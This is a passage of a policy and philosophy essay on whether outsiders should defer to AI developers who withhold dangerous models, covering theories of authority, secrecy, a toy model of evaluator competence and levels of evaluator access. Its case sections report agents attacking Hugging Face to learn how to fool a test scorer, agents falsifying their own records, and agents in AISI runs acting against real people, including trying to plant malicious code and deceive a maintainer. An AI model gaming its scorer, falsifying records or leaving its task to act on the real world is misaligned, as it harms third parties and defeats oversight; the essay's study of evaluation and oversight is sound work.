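But Raz also requires that people be able to know that an authority satisfies these requirements, as otherwise their belief in it is "haphazard". Developers may find this condition harder to meet. A developer that prevents anyone from checking its work may therefore undermine its own authority, however good its decisions are. It doesn't have to let the official check everything herself. A report from an independent institute, or a good record on claims that outsiders could check later, might be enough. Without any evidence of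 this kind, she has no reliable way, by Raz's standard, of telling whether she should follow the developer.

Placani doubts that people can meet this condition even in ordinary cases. She argues that if someone would do better by following an authority, they have a reason to act as if it were legitimate, which is different from a reason to believe that it is. She cites Michael Bratman's example of a person who believes that a very tall ladder is stable but won't rely on it until he has checked, because so much depends on it. An official could likewise believe that a developer is right and still refuse to make her hospitals depend on its judgment. Placani also points out that people may be unable to compare the value of better results with the value of deciding for themselves. A country might reasonably accept slightly worse security in exchange for control of its own health system, but it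 is hard to say how much worse would be too much.

Raz's account also requires an authority to act mainly on reasons that apply to the people it directs. A developer's instructions about repairing hospital software may well pass this test, because the developer and the official both want the hospitals to be safe. An order that a foreign government issues to protect its own national security probably won't. If the US keeps a model from the official's country to preserve an American advantage, the order may make sense for Americans but give her no reason to defer.

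Other philosophers reject the argument's first premise. Himma, in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right*, considers several readings of it and concludes that none justifies authority. *Legitimacy, Democracy and Razian Authority* presents objections to using it as a test for political authorities in particular, and Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, argues that it can't convincingly explain the authority of democratic decisions. Stephen Darwall, whose view Star and Delmas compare with Raz's, thinks authority requires the standing to make demands of people and hold them to account. For example, a neighbour who understood pensions would have no right to give a woman orders, even if obeying him might make her richer.

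### Dahl's case against guardians

Robert Dahl used "guardianship" to mean rule by those who supposedly know best, an idea that goes back to Plato. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), he argued that Americans had in effect handed decisions about these weapons to a small group of guardians. This is a close precedent for the official's problem because the subject was technical and partly secret, and mistakes could be catastrophic.

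Dahl thought that such decisions require moral judgment as well as technical knowledge, and that technical training doesn't improve moral judgment. A physicist can estimate how many people a bomb would kill, but she can't work out from that which risks are worth taking to deter a war. Guardians also need to care about the people they rule, and knowledge doesn't guarantee that they will. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl allowed that people can sensibly delegate decisions to experts, as patients do with doctors. But patients keep final control because they can change doctors or refuse treatment, and people who submit to guardians give that control up.

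Technical and moral questions may be harder to separate than this suggests, because if the official doesn't understand what a model can do, she may not know which moral questions it raises. Dahl's argument is also about people governing themselves, and a decision to share a dangerous model could harm people in other countries who had no say in it. So the argument gives the official a strong claim to make the final decision about her own hospitals, but a much weaker claim to decide who should have the model.

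In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court found a way for judges to use advice they can't check without handing over the decision. The court could not verify the secret method behind COMPAS, the sentencing tool. According to Rost, it let judges continue to see the scores, required written warnings about their limitations and ruled that a score could not determine a sentence. The official could treat a developer's recommendations similarly. Her ministry would read them and record how much weight it gave them, but somebody in the ministry would have to give reasons for the decision besides the recommendations and answer for it.

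### Secrets that are dangerous to share

Suppose that a laboratory discovers how to make a common virus far deadlier and refuses to publish the method. It has caused everyone else's ignorance, yet hardly anyone would say that this disqualifies it from asking them to stop looking. Its argument is roughly:

1. Some knowledge would allow people to cause terrible harm if it spread.
2. Outsiders can't fully judge how dangerous it is without having it.
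3. Preventing the harm is more important than letting outsiders judge.
4. Therefore, those who have the knowledge may keep it secret and make the decisions that depend on it.

This case is a serious problem for the view that a self-made gap always undermines authority, because the danger that justifies the secret also causes the ignorance. But the premises support letting the laboratory keep its secret much better than they support letting it make the decisions. The laboratory could keep its method to itself while a health ministry decided whether to stockpile vaccines. Anyone who wanted power could also claim to have a dangerous secret, so outsiders need some protection against bluffing.

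Thompson (1999) proposes that protection in *Democratic Secrecy*. Some policies work only if they are secret, but citizens can't hold officials to account for things they don't know about. His solution is to let a government keep something secret only if it justifies the secrecy in public. For example, a parliament can openly debate whether the police should use unmarked cars without publishing a list of the cars.

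It isn't enough to say that the public would agree if it knew. Immanuel Kant proposed a similar test, under which an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it couldn't survive being made public. A developer applying this test to itself would probably conclude that it passes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the test is hypothetical and so may leave room for actual secrecy. It also mentions the legal philosopher David Luban's suggestion that officials are more likely to make policies that could survive publicity if they expect those policies to be made public.

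Disclosing a practice can let outsiders challenge it even when they can't see each use of it. Users of Claude Fable 5 couldn't tell which answers Anthropic's hidden safeguards had weakened, but the system card disclosed the practice, so researchers could object to the secrecy and get the company to drop it.

Thompson's standard is harder to apply to the classified threshold in the US executive order of June 2026. Americans know that the threshold exists and can argue about whether it should be secret. The official abroad can argue about it too, but she has no vote in the US and nobody in Washington has to answer her. Keeping it secret could therefore be legitimate for Americans without giving her a reason to defer.

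*Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* revisits Thompson's argument in light of the idea that people should obey an authority because of who it is, whatever it orders. This might make secret orders easier to defend, since citizens wouldn't need to assess their content before obeying. But the essay concerns democratic states, and a developer can't claim the authority of an elected government.

### Two developers that differ in one way

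Arden and Calder are invented developers, each with a model that can break into hospital software. In both cases, an independent institute has confirmed the danger, but nobody in the official's ministry can judge the model, mainly because the developer has withheld it. The developer asks the ministry to follow its instructions on which flaws to fix and which to keep quiet about. The ministry would make more mistakes if it decided for itself.

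Arden lets the ministry's engineers train on its older models, and those who pass a test can examine its restricted model under supervision. Calder offers neither. Let us also suppose that Arden's training adds no risk, though in reality it might.

| Argument | On the first day | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| Critical theory principle, if it applies to companies | The ministry's acceptance justifies neither developer | Acceptance of Arden can count, because trained engineers could have advised against it |
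| Self-created necessity | Both developers helped to cause the ignorance | Arden has reduced it, while Calder has kept it going |
| Fricker on knowers | Neither wrongs the ministry if it listens | Calder may start to treat the ministry as incapable of learning |
| Raz on authority | The ministry should follow both, if the institute's report is good enough | It should follow both while their instructions remain better, but it can check only Arden's |
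| Dangerous secret | Supports both restrictions | Still supports Arden's, while Calder needs a reason for refusing training that adds no risk |
| Dahl on guardians | Neither should have the final say on the hospitals | Neither should have it |

On the first day, the ministry has about as much reason to follow Calder as to follow Arden. Having a way to become competent doesn't make the ministry's engineers any more competent until someone uses it. If an attack is likely that night, the official should tell the hospitals to follow the instructions, whichever developer issued them.

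If, three years later, Calder's instructions had got worse because its best staff had left or it had begun to favour its paying customers, the ministry might not notice until hospitals came under attack. Arden's ministry would have engineers who could spot the problem. Even someone who cares only about results therefore has a reason to prefer Arden, since the ministry will have to follow instructions for years without knowing in advance how good they will be.

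Suppose that Calder's instructions never get worse, and that everyone knows this. The hospitals are equally safe in both cases. Someone who judges authority only by its results has no objection left, but Dahl would still object that the ministry has no practical way to take the decision back. It can formally refuse to follow Calder, but it would be choosing blindly. Whether that matters when the results are equally good seems to be the main disagreement between those who think the loop undermines authority and those who don't, and more information about AI wouldn't resolve it.

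The comparison also assumes that the ministry can use what Arden offers. If the training takes two years and the ministry has three engineers, all busy, they can't take it in practice, and the official is no better off than she would be with Calder.

### Conditions under which deference survives

These arguments suggest five conditions that a developer or government should meet if it wants outsiders to defer to it despite having helped cause their ignorance. In an emergency that lasts days, the evidence and the scope of the request matter most, and the other conditions can wait. The longer the arrangement lasts, the more of the conditions the developer or government should meet.

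Someone other than the party asking for deference should provide evidence of the hazard. Otherwise anyone could gain authority by inventing a dangerous secret. The need for independent evidence follows from Raz's requirement that people be able to know whether an authority is legitimate, though he might accept a developer's good record instead of an independent test. Placani would doubt that either is enough to establish legitimacy. There may also be no time for a test, as when the US government acted within three days of Fable 5's release. The official could then defer at first and ask for the evidence within a fixed period.

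The restriction should be the narrowest that works. If a developer can prevent misuse while letting a few foreign institutes test the model, it can't cite misuse as a reason to exclude them. Article 25 similarly excuses a breach only if nothing else would have protected the interest at stake. A developer might object that it needs a margin for error, like the one Anthropic builds into its classifiers. A restriction may need a margin to work, but the developer should be able to explain its size. Raz's account doesn't require the narrowest restriction, because a broader one could be legitimate if people did better under it.

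Deference should be limited in scope and time. A developer that knows how its model attacks hospitals may deserve deference on which flaws to fix first, but that knowledge gives it no authority over whether a country should fund its own AI laboratory. Few people would dispute the limit on scope, but the time limit is harder to set because some information never becomes safe to release. A recipe for a deadly virus will be about as dangerous in ten years as it is today. For a restriction on sharing such information, a fixed review date therefore makes more sense than a fixed end date, and the developer should have to justify the restriction again at each review.

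Outsiders should have a right to contest the decision. Rost draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit, who thinks people are dominated when someone can interfere in their lives arbitrarily. On this view, the remedy is a practical ability to challenge, review and override decisions. Rost also uses Mark Bovens's account of accountability, which requires information about someone's conduct, a forum where they must defend it and a body that can impose consequences. He gives the US Food and Drug Administration's regulation of medical devices that use AI as an example that does well on all three. The agency knows far more about these devices than most patients do, but it publishes summaries of its decisions, its advisory committees meet in public and it can withdraw a product it has approved.

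Raz's account is in some tension with this condition. An authority is useful partly because people stop weighing the reasons it has already considered, and they would lose this benefit if they reopened every decision. Darwall's view supports the condition, since he ties authority to accountability. The two views are compatible if outsiders follow an urgent instruction first and contest it afterwards. A bigger problem is that no forum is currently required to hear an official from outside the US and the EU.

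The most disputed condition is a duty to help outsiders become able to judge. The self-created necessity argument supports it, because whoever keeps causing the ignorance shouldn't go on benefiting from it. Williams supports it indirectly, saying that liberals value free speech primarily because people need to know whether the state is meeting its basic duty to justify itself. People who can't judge a decision can't know this either. But his theory gives foreigners no claim to such help, Fricker would treat it mainly as a matter of fair distribution, and Raz doesn't require it as long as outsiders do better by deferring. A developer could add that, as a business, it isn't responsible for educating people, and that anyone it trains might misuse what they learn.

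The duty is easier to defend if it depends on how much of the ignorance the developer caused and how much deference it wants. A developer that withholds its model and leaves other people's decisions alone may owe outsiders no training. But one that wants a ministry to follow its instructions for years should teach the ministry's engineers to check those instructions, or pay someone else to do so. If a country would have had no experts even with full access to the model, the developer owes it less, though the official would still be unwise to leave her hospitals to the developer indefinitely.

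## Choosing which link to break and telling whether it has broken

The Mythos case showed at most a weak form of the loop, in which countries with few experts may have waited longer for access. If a developer did make access depend on competence, an official could ask it to admit everyone, set an easier entry test, or train people. Some of these remedies would achieve nothing on their own, as the example below illustrates with made-up numbers for how an institute learns.

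### A small model of the loop

Let *E* be outsiders' competence as a share of insiders', so that at 0.5 they are half as good at judging an AI model. Let *A* be their access, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). In each period 40% of what outsiders know goes out of date, and they gain 0.3 times their access:

*E* next period = 0.6 × *E* + 0.3 × *A*

The developer gives full access to anyone whose *E* is at least 0.5 at the start of the period. Everyone else gets 0.2, which might stand for the public version of the model and some published test results.

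Outsiders stop improving when they forget as much as they learn. They forget 40% of what they know each period, whatever their access. With full access they gain 0.3 each period and settle at 0.75, where they also lose 0.3. With restricted access they learn at the same underlying rate but gain only 0.06, so they settle at 0.15. Two institutes that start at 0.51 and 0.49 would be almost impossible to tell apart, but the first would climb towards 0.75 and the second sink towards 0.15.

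The table follows outsiders who start at 0.15 and get a temporary exemption from the entry test.

| Periods since the start | No exemption | Exempt for one period | Exempt for two periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.70 |

After one period of full access, the outsiders have more than doubled their competence, but they still fail the test, so they lose access and their competence falls again. If they get two periods, they pass and keep their access. A developer that ran a one-period pilot might conclude that outsiders can't reach the standard, when one more period would have been enough. An official who negotiates a pilot should therefore settle its length before it starts.

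Short bans can also have lasting effects. If a government completely cut off a group at 0.75 for one period, the group would fall to 0.45 and no longer qualify when the ban ended. If the government instead left the group with the restricted access that everyone else gets, the group would fall only to 0.51 and still qualify. The American ban of June 2026 lasted 18 days, which was probably too short to disqualify anyone in this way.

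If AI changed so fast that 70% of outsiders' knowledge went out of date each period, even outsiders with full access could sustain a competence of only 0.43. A group that started at 0.75 would fail the entry test after two periods. The test would look neutral because it would treat all outsiders alike, but eventually none of them would pass it.

### What each lever would do

Unconditional access eventually brings everyone to 0.75, and outsiders who start at 0.15 pass 0.5 after two periods. The other levers keep some kind of entry test. The next table shows how far each would have to move on its own, with everything else as in the first example.

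| Lever | Original value | Enough without any exemption | Enough with one exempt period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry threshold | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| Access for those who fail the test | 0.2 | Just over 0.67 | Just over 0.67 |
| Learning per unit of access | 0.3 | Just over 1.0 | 0.41 during that period |
| Share of knowledge that goes out of date | 40% | Just under 12% | Just under 12% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.35 would not by itself help outsiders who are stuck at 0.15. If someone also exempted them for a period, they would reach 0.39 and stay in. An official who can't get the threshold down to 0.15 might still get a modest reduction and a short exemption.

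Training can't replace access either. Outsiders would have to learn more than three times as much from restricted access to qualify on it alone. If people with full access also learned that fast, they would end up two and a half times as competent as the insiders, which is absurd. With full access, better training could raise the gain from 0.3 to 0.41, which would be enough for outsiders to qualify in a single period. Better training could also help if knowledge dated quickly. At 70% a period, a gain of 0.35 would keep an already qualified group qualified.

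Making knowledge last longer helps, but slowly. If only 10% of it went out of date each period, outsiders with restricted access would eventually qualify, but only after 15 periods. An institute can make its knowledge last longer by teaching staff general testing methods instead of the quirks of one model, and by recording what staff have learned before they leave.

These levers act on different links in the loop. A lower threshold or unconditional access makes ignorance count less against outsiders. Better training, longer-lasting knowledge and more generous restricted access reduce how much ignorance the restriction causes. None of them would have helped a foreign institute during the June ban, because the US government excluded people by nationality. An official should therefore find out why her country lacks access before she spends money on training, since training won't gain access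 if the decision doesn't depend on what people know.

The model leaves out the harm outsiders could do with access, which is partly why unconditional access looks so good. It also treats competence as a single number, although an institute can be good at testing an AI model's hacking ability and bad at testing its biology skills. It assumes outsiders have the staff and computers to use the access they get. Outsiders can also learn from each other and from open-weight models, which would raise the floor of 0.15. Since the model measures outsiders against insiders, it can't show whether the insiders are right.

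It also doesn't include deference. Outsiders could reach 0.75 while a developer ignores everything they say, or stay at 0.15 and still object loudly. To find out whether the dependence itself has lessened, the official has to look at what outsiders do.

### Signs that outsiders depend less on the developer

Four kinds of event are better evidence of an institute's independence from developers than the size of its staff, its budget or the number of models it has received. Those figures measure its resources, but a large institute may still only repeat what developers tell it.

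If outsiders find something the insiders missed, the evidence is stronger if the developer repeats the work and gets the same result, and weaker if the developer told them where to look. If they find nothing, the official can't tell whether there was anything to find. She could ask for a trial in which someone plants a known problem in a set of records for the outsiders to find.

Outsiders may also publish a disagreement with the developer. How often they disagree matters less than whether the developer could have stopped them from publishing and whether they would lose access for annoying it, since outsiders should agree with a developer that is right.

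A third sign is that outside reviews change a developer's decisions. Developers often announce improvements after a review, but they may have already planned them. To help tell whether the review made a difference, the official can ask a developer to say beforehand what it plans to do and which findings would change that plan.

Finally, outsiders may be able to keep working after a developer cuts them off. An institute can assess this without an actual cut-off by asking what its staff could still do tomorrow if they lost the model, the developer's data and any computing power the developer provides.

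Two reports from August 2026 show how these signs look in practice.

### Three visits to OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study the agents' behaviour. Six of the investigation's seven questions closely matched ones METR had already published, and OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

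OpenAI also set the dates, 26 June to 13 July, though agents had been leaving each other unauthorised messages since May and kept attacking OpenAI's own systems until 19 July. The investigators were not to examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. METR had wanted such investigations to look for root causes, though it acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

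Within these limits, the outside investigators found that their evidence was evidently missing most of the attack activity. By their second visit they had about 285 transcripts, records of what individual agents did and thought, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. In a random sample of 100 messages that agents had sent each other, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts.

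OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and found that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity. It then used a simpler search to select and supply almost 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that produced them. With the fuller set, they also discovered that agents had falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts. It isn't clear whether OpenAI already knew how much it had left out, so the investigators may not have found something insiders had missed. But they noticed that transcripts were missing without OpenAI pointing it out.

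They also changed one of OpenAI's decisions. On 3 August they had proposed that OpenAI collect broader data, but said they could go ahead without it if the report admitted the limitation. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because reconstructing the data would take a lot of extra time. After they showed how much was missing, OpenAI collected a nearly complete set and invited them back.

There is less evidence that they changed how OpenAI runs its models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) announced more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring of models' reasoning. In its technical report, OpenAI said the outside assessment "informed its own analysis". But OpenAI would probably have made changes like these anyway, because its agents had just broken into another company.

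The two accounts differ on the motive. OpenAI called agents' attempts to look up solutions online "a primary driver" of the incident. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers to their test, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. Among 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, about 60% were mainly motivated by the scorer, and about 30% wanted solutions or other agents' records. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators didn't have time to check them closely. OpenAI's post also describes the worry about the scorer, so the accounts differ mostly in emphasis. The difference still matters for preventing a repeat, because hiding the answers better wouldn't stop agents that already have them.

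The outsiders published some things that OpenAI had not. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) pointed out that OpenAI's report omitted the prompt the company had given the agents. In their answer about the instructions, Wijk and colleagues didn't reproduce the whole prompt, but they explained that it told agents they had to use one specified flaw and would fail if they used another approach. An official can infer that the agents weren't simply following vague orders. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasted the investigators' count of attackers with the earlier belief that there had been one or two.

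OpenAI struck out some non-public details and allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, although Wijk and colleagues' private version of the report had over 100. They paraphrased some of the rest. They also say that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no particular reason to doubt them. But a reader can't tell which passages they would have written differently if they hadn't needed OpenAI or its competitors to invite them again.

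The investigators would have struggled to continue if OpenAI had cut off their access. They worked in its offices, on its data, with about $400,000 of free use of its models. The transcripts were so long that they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. About 5% of the attacking agents had run on the same model, and the investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. After they left the offices, they could no longer check some details, such as whether one agent had carried out an experiment it had agreed to. If OpenAI hadn't invited them back after the first visit, they would have had to write their report from the selected transcripts.

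Ordinary testing before release wouldn't have caught the problem either, because OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the evaluation company Apollo Research, wrote on X that a badly behaved model could do harm during training or internal tests, Axios reported. If he is right, an institute with full access to every model a developer plans to sell could still know nothing about the most dangerous one.

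### The 122 test runs at AISI

AISI had more control over its work. It designed the exercise described in its *Incident Report*, although the developers supplied the restricted models and let AISI switch off their filters against hacking. In late July, AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated computer networks. In 10 runs, agents left the task and took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

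Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The difference in rates is less meaningful than it looks because the runs weren't independent. Later agents found and used things that an earlier one had left online. AISI also said it couldn't yet estimate how likely such behaviour would be elsewhere.

AISI wasn't looking for this behaviour. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and AISI stopped the runs within an hour. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents of their own by the time AISI published, so insiders already knew about the danger. But AISI could investigate without waiting for a developer to choose the question or hand over the records.

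AISI's report was unflattering to two developers and to AISI itself. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and some of its instructions wrongly indicated that they couldn't solve the task by the intended route. It had considered the risk of internet access acceptable with earlier models, and admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Its knowledge had gone out of date even though it had access to the models. An official reading the report should still ask AISI whether the developers saw it before publication and whether they could have cut anything.

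AISI then changed its own practices. Staff now have to justify giving agents internet access, and AISI is introducing monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. It also said it would ask METR to review the incident, although the two organizations hadn't agreed on the scope. These steps may make AISI a better evaluator, but they aren't evidence that it can change a developer's decisions.

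AISI did show that it could work without the models for a while. During the incident it switched off its staff's access to the most capable ones and kept studying the runs from its own records. In August it couldn't say when the agent had realised it was acting in the real world. By October, when AISI and Anthropic published findings on what appears to be the same incident, it could say that Mythos 5 had carried on after learning that its target was a real person. If a developer withdrew its model, AISI couldn't run new tests on it but would presumably still have the records of the old ones. METR and Redwood, however, had to leave most of their records at OpenAI.

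An entry test for restricted models strict enough to exclude AISI for its July incident would probably exclude OpenAI as well, so the incident gives little support to the argument that outsiders can't be trusted with those models. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped, according to OpenAI's technical report. Agents compromised Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems only on 19 July. AISI's incident and OpenAI's differ too much in scale to show that AISI is more careful than OpenAI.

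## Giving outsiders enough access to judge without passing on the capability

OpenAI's outside investigators depended on the records it chose to give them, while AISI could go back to its own records. An official negotiating for access should therefore settle the terms before anyone starts work. It helps to decide, in order, which claim she wants to check, the least access needed to check it, who gets that access, where they work and what they may publish. If she opens by asking for full access, the developer will probably refuse, and she may not need it.

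### Starting from the claim

If a developer claims that the public version of its model refuses to help attack hospitals, anyone with an account can test that. If it claims that the model could carry out such an attack, evaluators need access to a version with reduced safeguards. If it claims that the model has no backdoors, evaluators would want white-box access. If it claims that it followed its own safety rules before a release, evaluators need documents and interviews, and hardly need the model.

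Facts about a model can be more useful than deeper access to it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, give the example of GPT-4 drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing pictures from code. The drawing is less impressive if GPT-4 saw similar ones in training, which it may have, since people have posted many TikZ animals online. Searching the training data might show whether the model was reasoning or remembering, but asking it for more unicorns wouldn't.

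### Three levels of access

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for testing dangerous capabilities. Each level combines access to the model with information about it and time to use both.

| Level | What evaluators get | What they can establish | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, black-box | Queries to several versions, including a helpful-only one; the model's written reasoning; a switch for the classifiers; an outline of the training topics and safeguards | Obvious dangerous abilities and weaknesses | Little about the design, but a dishonest evaluator could misuse the helpful-only version |
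| 2, grey-box | All of the above, plus retraining on their own data, the probabilities behind the model's words, the classifiers' responses and details of the developer's test methods | Abilities that questioning misses, and more precise estimates | The model's size and parts of its design; ways around its safeguards |
| 3, white-box | All of the above, plus full access to the model's internal workings, its classifiers, and the developer's complete test reports | Hidden behaviour and deliberate underperformance | Possibly enough to reconstruct parts of the model; the exact settings of its filters |

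Evaluators want the probabilities at the second level because they reveal more than answers alone. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in every 1,000 attempts. Evaluators who see only the answers would need about 3,000 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If they could read the probabilities, they would see the 0.001 after a single query. This is harder with longer answers. The probabilities can also help someone work out the model's size and internal structure, so developers have a reason to hide them.

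A model may refuse to write attack code, or write it badly, because its developer trained it not to. Evaluators can test for this by retraining the model a little on their own examples. If the ability comes back, they know the safeguards had only hidden it.

White-box access probably gives the most accurate results, but the evidence comes from open-weight models. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluators who had tried it on a closed model. They suggest the first level for minor updates and low-risk models, the second for significant jumps in capability, and the third when the decision to release the model depends on the result. They think developers could offer the second level now.

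One kind of access doesn't make up for the lack of another. A complete list of the training data is unlikely to reveal a backdoor that evaluators could find by examining the model. Evaluators also need enough time, because in only a few days they can't use much of what the developer shows them.

### What access could give away

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) rates seven kinds of access against risks such as theft, tampering, jailbreaks and accidental leaks. The report, written for RUSI, drew on 39 experts and had Google's support. In its access-risk matrix, a high rating means that an attack would be much harder without that kind of access. A medium rating means that the access helps but isn't the main route, and a low rating means that it contributes only indirectly.

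Letting outsiders change a model's internals is rated the riskiest, because someone could insert a backdoor or remove the safeguards. Letting them read the internals is rated high-risk for theft and accidental leaks. Ordinary queries are among the safest kinds of access overall, but they are rated high-risk for jailbreaks, which people can find just by trying different prompts. A developer that allows only queries therefore still faces the risk of jailbreaks.

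The ratings are experts' judgments, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative, and some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of the real incidents they include did not involve evaluators. The most relevant is Meta's release of LLaMA to approved researchers in 2023, after which the full model, including its weights, appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Developers can fairly cite this as a reason not to rely on a list of approved people. But Meta had given researchers the weights, and evaluators can do most of their work while the weights stay on the developer's computers.

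Developers also worry that evaluators who work for several companies will carry know-how from one to another, perhaps unintentionally. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes how companies planning a merger handle a similar problem with "clean teams", whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Temporary accounts and limits on what each evaluator can see would also help.

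Another objection is that supervising evaluators takes time from the people who know the model best. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single person to coordinate the work. This would reduce the burden, but a serious evaluation will still take some staff time and may delay a release.

The matrix rates only the harm that access could do. A developer that relied on the matrix alone would conclude that the safest evaluator is one with no access, so the official should ask the developer to weigh the risk of a leak against the risk of missing a dangerous ability.

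### Keeping the evaluators' tests secret too

Evaluators have secrets as well. Bucknall and colleagues describe the conflict using sets. Let *P*(D) be the information a developer wants to hide from an evaluator, and *R*(E) the information the evaluator needs from the developer. There is a privacy problem if the two sets overlap:

*P*(D) ∩ *R*(E) ≠ ∅

The privacy problem is mutual if the evaluator also wants to hide something the developer needs, so that *P*(E) ∩ *R*(D) ≠ ∅ as well. For example, the evaluator may need a model without safeguards, which the developer would prefer to keep to itself. The developer may need to know that nobody is using that model to plan a real attack, while the evaluator wants to hide its test questions.

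The evaluator has good reasons to hide its test questions. If the questions end up in a model's training data, even by accident, a high score may show only that the model remembers the answers. Questions about hacking or weapons may themselves be dangerous. And a developer that knows how an evaluator will measure safety can build a model that does well on that measure without being safe.

To prevent theft, Hurel and colleagues suggest recording evaluators' sessions and reviewing the patterns in their queries, but this could let the developer read the tests. Bucknall and colleagues found that work on secure access mostly considers the developer's privacy and rarely the evaluator's. As a compromise, a third party could hold the records and open them only if there were signs of misuse.

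Where the evaluators work affects both sides' privacy. If they send queries from their own offices, the queries still pass through the developer's computers. They may get deeper access by working in the developer's offices, but they would be using equipment that the developer controls. A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer that even its owner can't look into, could in principle protect both sides. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that the non-profit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and AISI, but by January 2026 they had used it only on small systems not in commercial use.

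### Who can demand access and who has to ask

The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and any other information it needs from the developer of a general-purpose model to check that it is following the law. If that information isn't enough, or if the AI Office is investigating a serious risk to the EU, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

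These powers wouldn't help much with a model that its developer keeps off the European market, as Laura Caroli argued about Mythos. An official outside the EU can't use them at all, though she could ask the AI Office to share what it learns.

The EU's code of practice requires its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the word. The code allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, and Charnock and colleagues think these correspond to their three levels of access. On their reading, every signatory must give outside evaluators at least the first level, which includes a helpful-only version of the model. They admit that others could read the code differently, so a regulator that wants this level of access should write it into the agreement.

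Developers also run trusted-access programmes, which check who applicants are before giving them a less restricted model. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, does this for people who defend computer systems. A hospital's security team with access could find out whether the model can break into the hospital's systems, which may be what the official most needs to know. But the programme is for security work and, as Hurel and colleagues point out, doesn't cover other kinds of evaluation, so it wouldn't help her check a claim about biological weapons.

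METR has disclosed that OpenAI gave it "railfree" access to GPT-5.6 Sol, without the usual safeguards, for an evaluation before the model's release. This is closer to the access an evaluator needs, and disclosing it helps readers interpret METR's results. But OpenAI gave the access voluntarily, and a foreign institute isn't entitled to the same just because METR had it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

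In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with about as much access as employees have. Dario Amodei said that the evaluators should be free to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence".

According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, two people familiar with the talks said that, as of 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was asking only to remove confidential information from reports, not to approve their full text.

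Ten days later, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that was much closer to the promise. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have offices and computers at Anthropic and can use roughly the same systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

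METR is in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started there by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports. The middle tier gives evaluators more information and lets them publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge. Starting new evaluators on narrow work seems reasonable, but the public may never see an unfavourable report by a group in the lowest tier. If an evaluator hasn't published anything, the official should therefore find out its tier before drawing conclusions.

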